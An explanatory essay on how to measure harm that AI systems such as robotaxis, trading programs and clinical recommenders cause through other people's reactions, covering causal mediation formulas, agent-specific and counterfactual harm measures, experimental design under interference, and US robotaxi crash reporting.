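# Measuring the harm AI systems cause through other people's and systems' reactions

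## What counts as harm through someone else's reaction

An AI system can contribute to an injury or a loss indirectly, when people or other machines respond to what it does and their response hurts someone. For example, a driverless car brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the driver of the van behind it swerves and hits a cyclist. A trading program quickly sells a large holding, other programs sell because the price is falling, and investors who trade in those minutes lose money, roughly as some did in the US flash crash of May 2010. An AI system negotiating for one state in a crisis issues a threat, the rival state responds with a worse one, and the exchange ends in a war.

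All of these cases have the same three steps: the system acts, someone or something else reacts, and the reaction leads to harm. Traffic engineers used a similar sequence long before driverless cars. *Traffic Conflict Techniques for Safety and Operations* (Parker and Zegeer, 1989), a manual for people who watch intersections for the US highway authorities, describes a "traffic conflict" in stages. One vehicle makes a manoeuvre that puts a second vehicle in danger of a collision, and the second driver brakes or swerves, then continues through the intersection. The last stage is included because it lets the observer be fairly confident that the driver braked in response to the other vehicle and not to a traffic light or a nearby driveway.

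### Responders and direct harm

Harm through reaction occurs because another person or system, called the responder, reacted to what the AI system did. Direct harm comes from the AI system's own action, without a responder in between. A responder can be a driver, a government or another piece of software. The victim can also be the responder, as when a pedestrian jumps back from a robotaxi and breaks a wrist on the kerb.

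"Harm" must be defined broadly enough to cover lost savings and wars as well as crashes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the definitions in the car industry's safety standards. ISO 26262, a general standard for the electronics of road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people, and a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, uses a broader notion of loss that includes property, animals and the environment. The narrow meaning of harm is easy to widen, but the word "malfunctioning" is more of a problem, because a car that brakes exactly as its designers intended has not malfunctioned, even if the van driver swerves in response. A companion standard, ISO 21448, partly closes this gap by covering hazards from incomplete specifications and technical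 limits.

Harm can be direct even without contact, and harm through someone's reaction can involve contact. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen, often because a car had stopped when it could not handle a situation safely. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured a person. If a stopped robotaxi blocked a narrow street and a patient died while the ambulance waited, the harm would be direct despite the lack of contact, because the blockage would have caused the delay without any intervening action by the crew. If the ambulance driver instead mounted the pavement to get past and hit someone, the harm would come through the driver's reaction.

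A robotaxi may also brake sharply and be hit by the car behind. Although the robotaxi is physically involved in the collision, the outcome still depends on how the following driver reacts. A slow or weak reaction still counts as a reaction. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues take the same view in *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, which classifies dangerous encounters on the road. They list a delayed response, and even a complete lack of response, among the things that can produce a conflict. They call the road user who first does something surprising the "initiator" and the one who would have to act to avoid the danger the "responder", whether or not that person does anything.

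A vehicle can be the responder in one conflict and the initiator of another. In an example from Kusano and colleagues, car A pulls out at an intersection, car B brakes for it, and car C, following B, has to brake as well. They treat this as two conflicts, the first initiated by A and the second by B. If C had to respond directly to A's move, A would be the initiator in both. So the length of the chain depends partly on who was reacting to whom, which an outside observer often has to guess.

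### Compared with what?

Whether an action led to harm depends on a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the AI system had acted differently, all else equal. The total effect is the difference in harm between the two actions through every causal path.

"All else equal" means holding fixed the circumstances at the moment of the action, such as the weather and the van's distance behind the car, but not what the van driver does next. If an analyst keeps the driver's behaviour the same in both versions, the calculation leaves out the effect it is meant to measure.

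Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, show why this matters with a hospital example. An AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The system recommends treatment C and the patient does badly. Had it recommended treatment E, the patient would probably have done better. That difference may be due to the clinician rather than the treatments, because suggesting E might have led the clinician to step in and choose something else. The total effect of the recommendation is real either way, but working out how much of it came through the clinician takes further formulas for splitting effects.

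Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on the alternative it is compared with. *Counterfactual harm (2022)* uses examples from medicine, where the natural comparison for a drug is a placebo and for a negligent decision is standard clinical practice. For a car that braked hard, the alternative might be not braking, braking more gently, or doing whatever a careful human driver would have done, and these three comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same crash.

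In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say that an event harms someone when it causes an outcome worse for that person than some default. In one of their examples, an autonomous car approaches a stationary car on a highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, who would have ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away. It steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is injured. If the car had done nothing, both drivers would have fared much worse. Bob argues that, if warned, he would have swerved around the obstacle without being injured.

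The car helped Bob compared with doing nothing, but whether it helped him compared with warning him depends on a reaction that never happened and that no sensor could have recorded. Beckers and his co-authors think a good definition of harm should make disagreement about the default explicit. That seems right, and in practice a figure for harm through reaction means little until whoever produced it states the alternative action.

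A total effect also has to include the good an action does. If the driverless car had braked for a child instead of a plastic bag, the cyclist's injury would still be harm through reaction, but braking might well have done more good than harm by saving the child's life.

### Contact, fault and making a difference

After the van hits the cyclist, the driverless car's operator might say that its car touched nothing and was not at fault. The first claim is about physical contact, and it is true. The second is a judgement under some rule, such as traffic law or an insurer's practice, and it may also be true, since the van was probably too close. Whether the car made a difference is a separate question about the counterfactual. It did if the van would have carried straight on had the car not braked.

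An AI system can also break the law without its violation contributing to the harm. For example, a drunk driver might cross the centre line and hit a robotaxi travelling slightly over the speed limit. If the same crash would have happened at the legal speed, the robotaxi's speeding made no difference.

Road-safety specialists routinely separate these questions. Kusano and colleagues state that initiating a conflict is unrelated to legal fault. In their example, a lead car brakes suddenly for a child and a tailgater hits it. The lead car is the initiator, but the law would typically put all the fault on the follower. Highway engineers make a related distinction for roads. In the Federal Highway Administration's training text *Foundations of Road Safety*, a road is "nominally" safe if it meets the design standards and "substantively" safe if it has fewer crashes than expected, and it can be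 one without being the other.

People disagree about whether to count only the crashes that are a robotaxi's fault. Koopman sets out both sides in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, but he is firmly against counting only at-fault crashes. Supporters say that a company should not suffer in public opinion for crashes it did not cause, that insurance data on blame already exist, and that a fleet of cars that are never at fault might have far fewer crashes once it replaced human drivers. Koopman responds with a hypothetical robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect, so human drivers keep running into the back of it. It is never at fault, but it crashes twice as often as a human driver, and the lack of fault does not make its passengers any safer. He had made the same argument in *The AV Blame Game (2022)*, with an example in which the number of crashes doubles and every crash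 is provably someone else's fault.

The thought experiment shows that a fault count cannot measure total harm. It does not show how often real robotaxis behave like this, and Koopman does not claim that it does. A fault count may still be useful next to a full count. Koopman suggests comparing the two, because the gap could show whether robotaxis have made traffic safer or merely shifted blame onto human drivers.

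Contribution is a looser idea than fault, and more useful for measurement. Kusano and colleagues borrow a test from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, under which a factor contributes if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. A short circuit, for example, burns a house down only if there is flammable material nearby and no firefighters are at hand. Likewise, the injury required both the car's hard braking and the van following close behind. Removing either would have prevented it, so counterfactuals alone cannot divide the injury into, say, 30% for the car and 70% for the van. That takes a separate rule for assigning shares, which leads back towards fault.

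The list of possible contributing factors also has no natural limit. The van driver's bad night's sleep and the plastic bag would both qualify. To limit the list, Kusano and colleagues count only factors that an observer could readily see at the time. That rule is sensible for coding crash videos, but it leaves out anything about a driver's state of mind.

An action can seem to cause harm even when it makes no difference to the final outcome. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. Most people would still say that the drone harmed the refugees. Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm allows for this because the analyst can hold some actual facts fixed, such as the fact that the rebels never attacked, when asking what would have happened without the bombing. Most statistical studies do not hold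 facts fixed in this way. They estimate differences in outcomes, so they do not count harm that would have happened anyway by another route.

### Where the subject stops

People often do harm because they relied on an AI system. Whether this belongs to the subject depends on whose act does the damage. If a doctor gives the wrong treatment because software misread a scan, the doctor's act harms the patient, and the doctor is a responder in the full sense. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the reporting of serious incidents, lists this case as an example of indirect harm. Its test is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Companies do not yet have to apply this test for most purposes, because the EU has moved the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 (Mills, *EU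 AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

Another of the European Commission's examples fits this category less well. In it, recruitment software discards strong candidates because of their sex or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the rest. If no person looks at the discarded applications, the software has caused the harm by itself, so the example is better classed as direct harm. The Commission would also exclude harm due to unexpected use or unexpected errors by users, which may be a fair limit on what a company must report but does not change what caused the harm.

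The AI system's own later actions do not count as reactions. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. The robotaxi itself dragged her, so the harm from the dragging was direct, however many steps led to it.

Some harms arise through very long chains of reactions. Koopman and Widen also worry that robotaxis could draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer per mile than cars, and so increase deaths. This meets the definition, since passengers are reacting to the service. Economists would call many such harms externalities, meaning harms that fall on people outside the decision, and *Society-in-the-Loop (2017)* warns that they are hard to quantify when they arise through long, indirect causal chains. The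 evidence is much better for reactions that follow a particular action within seconds or minutes.

### Harm and danger that go uncounted

Two errors are common in measuring this kind of harm. One is to count only the system's direct effects. The driverless car in the opening example hit nothing, so a count of its collisions would miss the cyclist who ended up in hospital. An investigator makes the same error by looking only at the selling program's own trades in a market, as does an analyst who scores only the first threat in a crisis, which by itself injured nobody.

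US crash reporting has a rule designed to avoid this. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator, counts an automated vehicle as involved in a crash if it hits another road user or if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact, for example by braking or steering. This definition covers the cyclist, but a company has to report only the crashes it has notice of, and it may never hear about one that happened behind its car.

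The other error is to miss danger because somebody else averted the harm. Suppose the van driver swerves and narrowly misses the cyclist. NHTSA's definition of a crash requires a physical impact, so there is no crash to report, even if the same car provokes the same swerve every day. The Federal Highway Administration compares this to a smoker, who has a higher risk of lung cancer even if no cancer has yet been detected. Waiting for crashes is also slow. Parker and Zegeer describe an intersection where yearly accident counts range from 10 to 24, so an engineer would learn very little about the normal count from one or two years of data.

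A robotaxi's clean crash record may be due largely to the people around it. Drivers are supposed to make up for each other's mistakes where they can, as Koopman points out in *The AV Blame Game*. The same robotaxi will therefore look safer among alert drivers than among tired ones. Crash records also leave out the crashes a robotaxi prevents by avoiding other people's mistakes. Near misses are still not injuries, so estimating expected harm from a count of them requires an assumption about how often evasive action fails.

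No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Causal theory defines which outcomes to compare. Crash and trading records document real harm, but they don't show what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Before-and-after studies try to estimate that from other times or places. Driving experiments and simulations can replay a moment with a different action, provided the reactions in them are realistic. Crisis games and safety tests of AI models mostly show what a system would do and, at best, how a simulated opponent would respond. Court cases can reconstruct a single chain of events in great detail, usually to decide who must pay.

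## Separating the direct effect from the effect through others

An engineer can find out whether hard braking leads to more crashes than gentle braking by comparing the two fairly. It is harder to find out how much of the difference comes from how the drivers behind react, because that depends on a case nobody can observe, in which a car brakes hard but the driver behind reacts as if it had braked gently.

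In an example with invented numbers, a driverless car detects an object that may or may not be solid 1,000 times, always with another vehicle behind it. The vehicle behind swerves 200 times if the car brakes hard and 20 times if it brakes gently. However the car braked, 5% of these swerves end in a crash between other vehicles. When the vehicle behind doesn't swerve, the car itself crashes in 0.1% of cases after braking hard and 0.4% after braking gently, because gentle braking leaves less room to stop when the object turns out to be solid.

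| Per 1,000 sightings | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves by the follower | 200 | 20 |
| Crashes between other vehicles | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Crashes of the car itself | 0.8 | 3.92 |
| All crashes | 10.8 | 4.92 |

The total effect of braking hard instead of gently is 5.88 extra crashes per 1,000 sightings (10.8 against 4.92), which makes hard braking more than twice as dangerous. An engineer who counts only the car's own contacts will think hard braking is about five times safer, because those crashes fall from 3.92 to 0.8.

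### The formulas

Let Y be 1 if a crash happens and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the follower swerves and 0 otherwise. Y(hard) is the outcome if the car brakes hard, and M(hard) is what the follower then does. Y(hard, M(gentle)) is the outcome if the car brakes hard but the follower does what he would have done after gentle braking. E is the average over all sightings.

- Total effect = E[Y(hard)] − E[Y(gentle)]
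- Natural direct effect = E[Y(hard, M(gentle))] − E[Y(gentle)]
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(gentle, M(hard))] − E[Y(gentle)]

The direct effect is the result of changing the braking while the follower behaves as before, and the indirect effect is the result of changing the follower's behaviour while the braking stays the same. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Sander Greenland formalised the direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure". The name "natural" comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which he first presented in 2001. One of Pearl's examples is a firm that is considering hiding a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to know the natural direct effect of the decision, which excludes the competitor's response. If it would rather bluff the competitor into believing that it has taken the decision, it needs to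 know the natural indirect effect.

In the braking example, the direct effect is the change in crashes if the car brakes hard but the number of swerves stays at the 20 that gentle braking provokes. The swerves still lead to one crash, but the other 980 sightings lead to 0.98 crashes instead of 3.92, so the direct effect is −2.94. The indirect effect is the change if the car still brakes gently but the number of swerves rises to 200. Those swerves lead to 10 crashes and the other 800 sightings to 3.2, for a total of 13.2, which is 8.28 more than the original 4.92.

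These two figures add up to 5.34, not 5.88, because they leave out an interaction of 0.54. Hard braking protects the car only when the follower doesn't swerve, and it causes 180 extra swerves. In each of those, hard braking loses its advantage of 0.3 percentage points, and 180 × 0.003 is 0.54. The general formula, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* takes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, gives the same result here, since 10.8 − 13.2 − 1.98 + 4.92 = 0.54. An interaction can even make up the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates a protein and then needs that protein to fight the disease. The drug works, but its direct and indirect effects are both zero because neither the drug nor the protein does anything alone.

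Many analysts prefer to split the total into two parts, and they can include the interaction in either one. Including it in the indirect effect gives a direct effect of −2.94 and an indirect effect of +8.82, while including it in the direct effect gives −2.40 and +8.28. Two studies of the same data could therefore publish different figures for the harm through other drivers without either making a mistake.

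Under hard braking, the car's own contacts fall by 3.12, which doesn't match any of these direct effects. The fall is partly due to the follower's extra swerves, which leave the car fewer chances to hit something. So even an engineer who wanted only the direct effect could not get it from the car's own crash log.

The direct effect includes everything that bypasses the recorded reaction, which in this example is a swerve, so the split is only as accurate as the description of what the responder did. If the follower failed to brake in time and hit the back of the car, his slow response would have helped cause the harm, but a variable that records only swerves would count the crash as part of the direct effect.

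Pearl contrasts natural effects with controlled ones, for which the analyst sets everyone's reaction to the same value. Hard braking would prevent three crashes per 1,000 sightings if no follower ever swerved, and none if every follower did. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables fixed cannot switch off the direct path.

### Why an experiment is not enough

A company could choose at random how its car brakes and record every crash, including those behind the car. That would give it a sound estimate of the total effect, but not of the split. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, set out four standard assumptions that together are enough for the split. Applied to braking, they are roughly these:

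- What happened after the car braked hard is what hard braking would lead to in that situation (consistency).
- Every kind of situation includes some cases of each type of braking and each reaction (positivity).
- After the analyst allows for measured conditions such as rain, no hidden factor affects both the braking and what follows it, or both the swerve and the crash (single-world ignorability).
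- After the same allowance, what the follower would do after one type of braking gives no clue to whether a given reaction to the other type would end in a crash (cross-world ignorability).

Randomizing the braking rules out hidden causes of the braking, but the swerve and the crash can still share a hidden cause. For example, a tired driver may be more likely to swerve and also more likely to hit something when he does.

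The cross-world assumption is the most disputed. Suppose the 20 drivers who would swerve even for gentle braking are unusually nervous, and hard braking would make them swerve so wildly that 30% of them would crash. Hard braking could still lead to 200 swerves and 10 crashes in all, six of them involving these 20 drivers. Every number in the table would stay the same, but the direct effect would change from −2.94 to +2.06. An experiment on how the car brakes would not distinguish the two cases.

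Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe a hypothetical medical case with the same structure. A gene slows people's walking unless they have had a knee replaced, and worsens scarring only if they have. Nothing confounds the relation between walking speed and quality of life within either group, yet the usual formula still splits the direct and indirect effects incorrectly. To check the cross-world independence assumption, a researcher would have to expose the same person to both conditions and restore everything to its starting point in between. This is rarely possible with people, but it can be done in simulation if the models of human responses are realistic.

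The assumptions become even harder to meet when responders think ahead. A driver who has followed robotaxis before may expect sudden stops and leave a longer gap. The effect of one hard stop then depends on how often the fleet braked hard last month, so "hard braking" no longer describes a single action. If a government in a crisis answers every serious threat with a counter-threat, there is no data on serious threats that went unanswered.

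A threat also changes what the rival believes about the other side's intentions, and that belief influences both the rival's immediate answer and the later course of the crisis. Statisticians call a variable like this an intermediate confounder, because the action affects it and it affects both the reaction and the outcome. Andrews and Didelez show that an intermediate confounder generally prevents an analyst from recovering the natural direct and indirect effects, even if the analyst has measured it perfectly. This looks like the normal case in crises and markets, since most of what a strategic responder does is form beliefs about the other side.

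### Limits and substitutes

Without the cross-world assumption, an analyst can still calculate a range for the direct effect. Andrews and Didelez give a formula for cases where the action, reaction and outcome each have two values. In the braking example, the direct effect could be anywhere from −4.92 to +16.08 crashes per 1,000 sightings. At the upper end, all 20 drivers who would swerve for gentle braking would crash if the car braked hard. Unlike a margin of error, this range would not shrink with more data. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) extends such ranges to two reactions in sequence, as when one driver responds to another driver's swerve.

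Nabi and Benkeser note that these ranges are sometimes wider than they need to be, and that a justified assumption about behaviour can narrow them. For example, it seems safe to assume that anyone who would swerve for gentle braking would also swerve for hard braking. The range for the direct effect then shrinks to between −4.12 and +6.08, mainly because hard braking leads to only 10 swerve crashes in total. The direct effect could still be negative or positive. The total effect is 5.88 throughout.

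Some statisticians avoid the cross-world assumption by estimating an "interventional" effect instead. The analyst imagines giving each follower a reaction drawn at random from those that drivers show after hard braking. In the braking example, this gives an indirect effect of 8.28 and a direct effect of −2.40. Nabi and Benkeser object that the result does not necessarily describe how the action works, and that hardly anyone would carry out such an intervention.

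"Separable" effects depend on splitting the action into two parts, one that works only through the reaction and one that bypasses it. A trading program can sell the same shares on an open exchange or in a private deal, so the sale can be separated fairly well from its visibility. Hard braking is difficult to split this way because the vehicle behind reacts to the same slowing that keeps the car from hitting the object.

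Nabi and Benkeser propose looking for a trait, present beforehand, that identifies who will react. For example, if everyone following closer than a certain distance swerved in response to hard braking, and nobody further back ever did, the analyst could tell from following distance what each driver would do after hard braking. The analyst would then no longer have to combine two incompatible worlds. They do not claim that such traits are common, and human drivers are probably not that consistent.

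A decision about how the car should brake should usually be based on the total effect, since the cyclist is injured whether the harm comes directly or through someone else's reaction. Separating the two effects requires extra assumptions, and is useful mainly when someone could change the reaction without changing the action, for instance by making the brake lights brighter.

### Following an effect through chosen agents

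When an AI system and the people around it act many times in turn, as in a hospital, a market or a crisis, each action can influence all the later ones, so there may be exponentially many causal paths from one action to the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore group the paths by who acts along them. They define the agent-specific effect as the part of an action's effect that passes through the behaviour of a chosen set of agents.

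In their sepsis example, the question is how much recommending treatment E instead of C would have changed through the clinician alone. The calculation uses three versions of events:

1. The AI system recommends E. The analyst lets everything run and notes what the clinician does at each step.
2. The AI system recommends C, and everything happens as it really did.
3. The AI system recommends C and later makes the same recommendations as it really did, but the clinician takes the actions noted in version 1.

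The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2. When there is one action and one reaction, it equals the natural indirect effect, in which the car brakes gently but the van driver reacts as if it had braked hard.

An older measure, the path-specific effect, uses only two worlds, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show how it can go wrong. For example, a clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over only when the patient is in a critical condition. A different first treatment could change the patient's condition and so cause the clinician to take over later. The path-specific effect through the clinician is still always zero, because the calculation blocks the first treatment's influence on the patient's later condition. If the analyst unblocks that influence, the measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

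Agent-specific effects generally cannot be worked out from data, even from experiments. Triantafyllou and colleagues make this possible by assuming noise monotonicity. In their model, each variable depends on its causes and on a random noise term. Noise monotonicity means that the variable's possible values can be ordered so that, whatever the causes, more noise never leads to a lower value. If the noise is a driver's nervousness, anyone nervous enough to swerve for gentle braking also swerves for hard braking.

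They prove that the assumption, together with independent noise terms, is enough to identify the effect, and that a model satisfying the assumption can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in their setting. The method is therefore widely usable, but the assumption can never be proved false from observed behaviour. It may well be false for strategic responders. One government might give way to a strong threat and defy a weak one, while another does the opposite, so no single ranking by belligerence would fit both.

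Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In one, six agents moved through a small network and tried to spread out evenly over three end points. The researchers had built the causal model, so they knew the right answers. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed chance of an agent moving at random was off by up to 0.05. Putting the possible moves in the wrong order could cause large errors, although completely reversing the correct order caused only small ones.

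The other setting was a sepsis simulator in which an AI system chose among eight treatments and a clinician could override it. The researchers identified 9,197 alternative actions, by either party, that would each have raised the chance of avoiding a failed treatment by at least 80 percentage points. Even with the clinician's trust in the AI system set fairly high, at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 40% of the AI system's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so much of the apparent benefit of a better recommendation came from what the clinician would have done next. The clinician-specific effect correctly fell to zero when the clinician trusted the AI system completely, while the path-specific measure stayed positive.

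The "clinician" was a computer program, and a single number set how often it overrode the AI system. The results therefore show that the measure behaves sensibly, but not how strongly real doctors respond to recommendations. The researchers also did not know the true causal model in the sepsis setting, so they repeated the analysis with five random orderings and found that the main pattern held.

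A follow-up by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divides the whole effect of an action into parts. In one simulated case where treatment failed, overriding the AI system at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. Of that effect, 45.6% ran through later decisions and 54.4% through the patient's condition. The later decisions include the AI system's own, so not all of the 45.6% ran through others. The researchers divide this share between the clinician and the AI system using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams of AI agents built on language models, treats agent-specific effects as a theoretical basis for working out which agent caused a team's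 failure.

### Who caused a single swerve?

Averages over 1,000 sightings do not show who caused a particular crash. For single events, many researchers use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of "actual cause". Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, state its current version in three conditions. First, the supposed cause and the outcome both happened. Second, if the cause had been different, the outcome would not have happened, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were. Third, the cause includes nothing unnecessary. A cause that meets these conditions without any other facts being held fixed is a "but-for" cause.

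Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard just as a second car cuts in front of the van behind it, and the van swerves into a cyclist. If the van driver could have coped with either car's move alone, each move is a but-for cause. If either move alone would have made him swerve in the same way, neither is a but-for cause, because he would still have swerved without it. In that second case, under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the two moves together are the cause and each is part of it.

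The answer changes again if the driver was already swerving because of the robotaxi when the second car cut in, and would otherwise have swerved for that car a moment later. The definition lets the analyst hold fixed the fact that the second car did not trigger the swerve. With that fact fixed, the driver would not have swerved if the robotaxi had not braked, so the braking is a cause and the cutting in is not.

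Kerkhove and colleagues prove that, under this definition, a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided everyone else acted as the causal model specifies. If the robotaxi's move and the second car's move were each enough to make the van swerve, the two cars could have prevented the crash together but not alone.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Jonathan Richens and his colleagues measure the harm an action does by comparing it with a default action. Harm is the expected amount by which a person would have been better off under the default, counting cases where they would have been worse off as zero. Benefit is the expected amount by which the person would have been worse off under the default, with the opposite cases counted as zero. Richens and his colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals expected welfare under the action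 minus expected welfare under the default.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a riskier drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival rates alone cannot distinguish the drugs, because 80% of patients survive with either. But the riskier drug kills some patients who would have lived without it (10% of all patients), and the safer one kills none.

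In the braking example, the total effect of 5.88 crashes is also a difference, the crashes hard braking causes minus the crashes it prevents. If every crash under gentle braking would also have happened under hard braking, hard braking causes 5.88 crashes and prevents none. If none of them would have, it causes 10.8 and prevents 4.92. The people harmed would mostly be outside the car and those who benefit mostly inside it, so some people would object to subtracting the benefit from the harm.

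The two-car swerve is a difficult test for this measure. We can take gentle braking as the robotaxi's default and staying in lane as the second car's. If the van swerved only because both cars acted, the measure attributes the whole of the cyclist's injury to each car, so it counts the injury twice. It attributes no harm to either car if one car's action would have been enough to make the van swerve, even though the cyclist was injured. Richens and his colleagues developed their basic measure for one agent taking one action, and they offer a path-dependent version for more complicated cases.

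Beckers and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring actual causation instead of a simple difference. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) makes their definition contrastive, so that braking hard rather than gently causes an injury rather than no injury. When the van was already swerving because of the robotaxi, the basic measure from *Counterfactual harm* gives zero, because the second car would have caused the same injury a moment later. On Beckers and colleagues' account, the robotaxi's braking harmed the cyclist, for the same reason that the drone in their earlier example harmed the refugees. But when either car was enough to cause the injury, their definition attributes it to both cars' moves together and doesn't give each car a share.

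The Shapley value, one rule for assigning shares, would assign half the injury to each car, whether both moves were necessary or either one alone was enough. Courts have their own tests for legal causation.

Nobody seems to have fully joined these two lines of work. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest an "agent-specific counterfactual harm", meaning the harm an action causes through a chosen set of agents. This would be close to a formal definition of harm through others' reactions, but it would rest on the assumptions of both approaches, which are hard to check.

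### When one car's treatment changes another's outcome

In real traffic, the 1,000 sightings affect one another, which the formulas above don't account for. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment one unit receives, such as a car's braking software, changes the outcome for another.

Suppose a company installs hard-braking software in a random half of its robotaxis in one city and gentle-braking software in the rest. A van behind one of the hard-braking cars swerves and hits a robotaxi with the gentle-braking software, and the log records the crash under gentle braking. Other drivers may also learn that robotaxis stop suddenly. They can't see which software a car has, so they may leave more room behind all of them. Crashes would then fall in both halves of the fleet, and comparing the halves would not show the improvement. Randomising more cars in the same city would not remove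 either error.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups, or clusters. The company randomly assigns each city either the hard-braking or the gentle software, installs it in every robotaxi there, and counts all crashes on the streets where the robotaxis drive, including those that don't involve a robotaxi directly. Most reactions stay within a city, so comparing the two groups of cities captures them. The comparison estimates the total effect of switching an entire fleet, which is probably what a regulator would want to know.

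Clustering cars by city makes the estimate less precise. Cars in one city share weather, roads and driving habits, so each extra car adds less information than an independent one would. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cars per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cars in the same cluster. With 200 cars per cluster and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 5, so 1,000 cars are worth about 200 independent ones. Crashes are also rare, and few companies operate in enough cities to make up for the lost precision.

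Cluster designs can also isolate some of the effect on others. The company could install the hard-braking software in 80% of its cars in some cities and 20% in others, choosing the cars at random within each city. Apart from chance, any difference between the gentle-braking cars in the two sets of cities is the effect of the rest of the fleet on those cars. This comparison does not show which driver's reaction was responsible, and it misses cyclists and vans unless the company counts their crashes too.

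A company that operates in only one city can randomise time periods instead. It switches the whole fleet between hard and gentle braking on different days, in random order, and compares the results. An exchange could do the same with a rule for trading programs. Everyone in the city or market faces the same treatment at any moment, so a reaction that occurs in the same period as its cause is counted under the correct treatment.

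The weakness of this design is carryover. If robotaxis brake hard on Monday and gently on Tuesday, drivers who leave longer gaps on Tuesday because of Monday's braking will distort Tuesday's results. Experimenters can lengthen the periods or discard the data just after each switch, which works well when reactions fade quickly, as they often do among trading programs that respond within a fraction of a second. But if drivers take months to learn how a fleet drives, each period would have to last many months, and by then the traffic, the season and probably the software would have changed as well.

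## Crash records of driverless cars

Most of the evidence on how other drivers react to robotaxis comes from past crashes. US companies must report these crashes to the federal government, and researchers use the reports to compare robotaxis with human drivers. The results depend heavily on which crashes companies must report and which of those researchers count.

### What companies have to report

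NHTSA's reporting order applies if the automated driving system was running during a crash or in the 30 seconds before it. It covers crashes to which a robotaxi contributed, or allegedly contributed, even if nothing touched the robotaxi. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives the current thresholds. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed a tow, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. The company reports other crashes monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the robotaxi struck something.

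Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash, however small. The new thresholds exclude many minor crashes, but unevenly. A company must still report a crash if its robotaxi bumps the car ahead and does $500 of damage, but not if the robotaxi brakes suddenly and the car behind hits it and does the same damage. Waymo (2025), which runs by far the largest US robotaxi service, calls this an "asymmetric reporting requirement" and has stopped comparing its count of all crashes with a human benchmark. Many of the missing crashes, though minor, are the kind that a following driver's reaction produces. A study of hard braking that uses data from before and after the change could therefore find a false drop in rear-end crashes.

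NHTSA collects the crash reports to look for defects and doesn't ask how far the vehicles drove. Waymo publishes its mileage, but most other companies publish little or nothing, so almost all the crash rates available for US robotaxis are Waymo's.

### Crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi

Waymo publishes a count of its crashes next to an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts a crash only if its vehicle was in traffic, not parked, and something made contact with it. Waymo explains that its human figures come from police records, which leave out vehicles that nothing touched. Counting Waymo's no-contact crashes but not those of human drivers would make Waymo's crash rate look too high by comparison.

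This is a fair reason, because police data also omit a human driver who brakes for a plastic bag and drives on while the van behind swerves into a cyclist. But a fleet's score stays the same however many of these crashes it provokes, so the comparison cannot show whether robotaxis provoke more or fewer of them than human drivers do.

A driverless car can contribute to a crash without touching another vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a case from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto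 the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so a rule that counts only crashes involving contact with the Waymo excludes this one.

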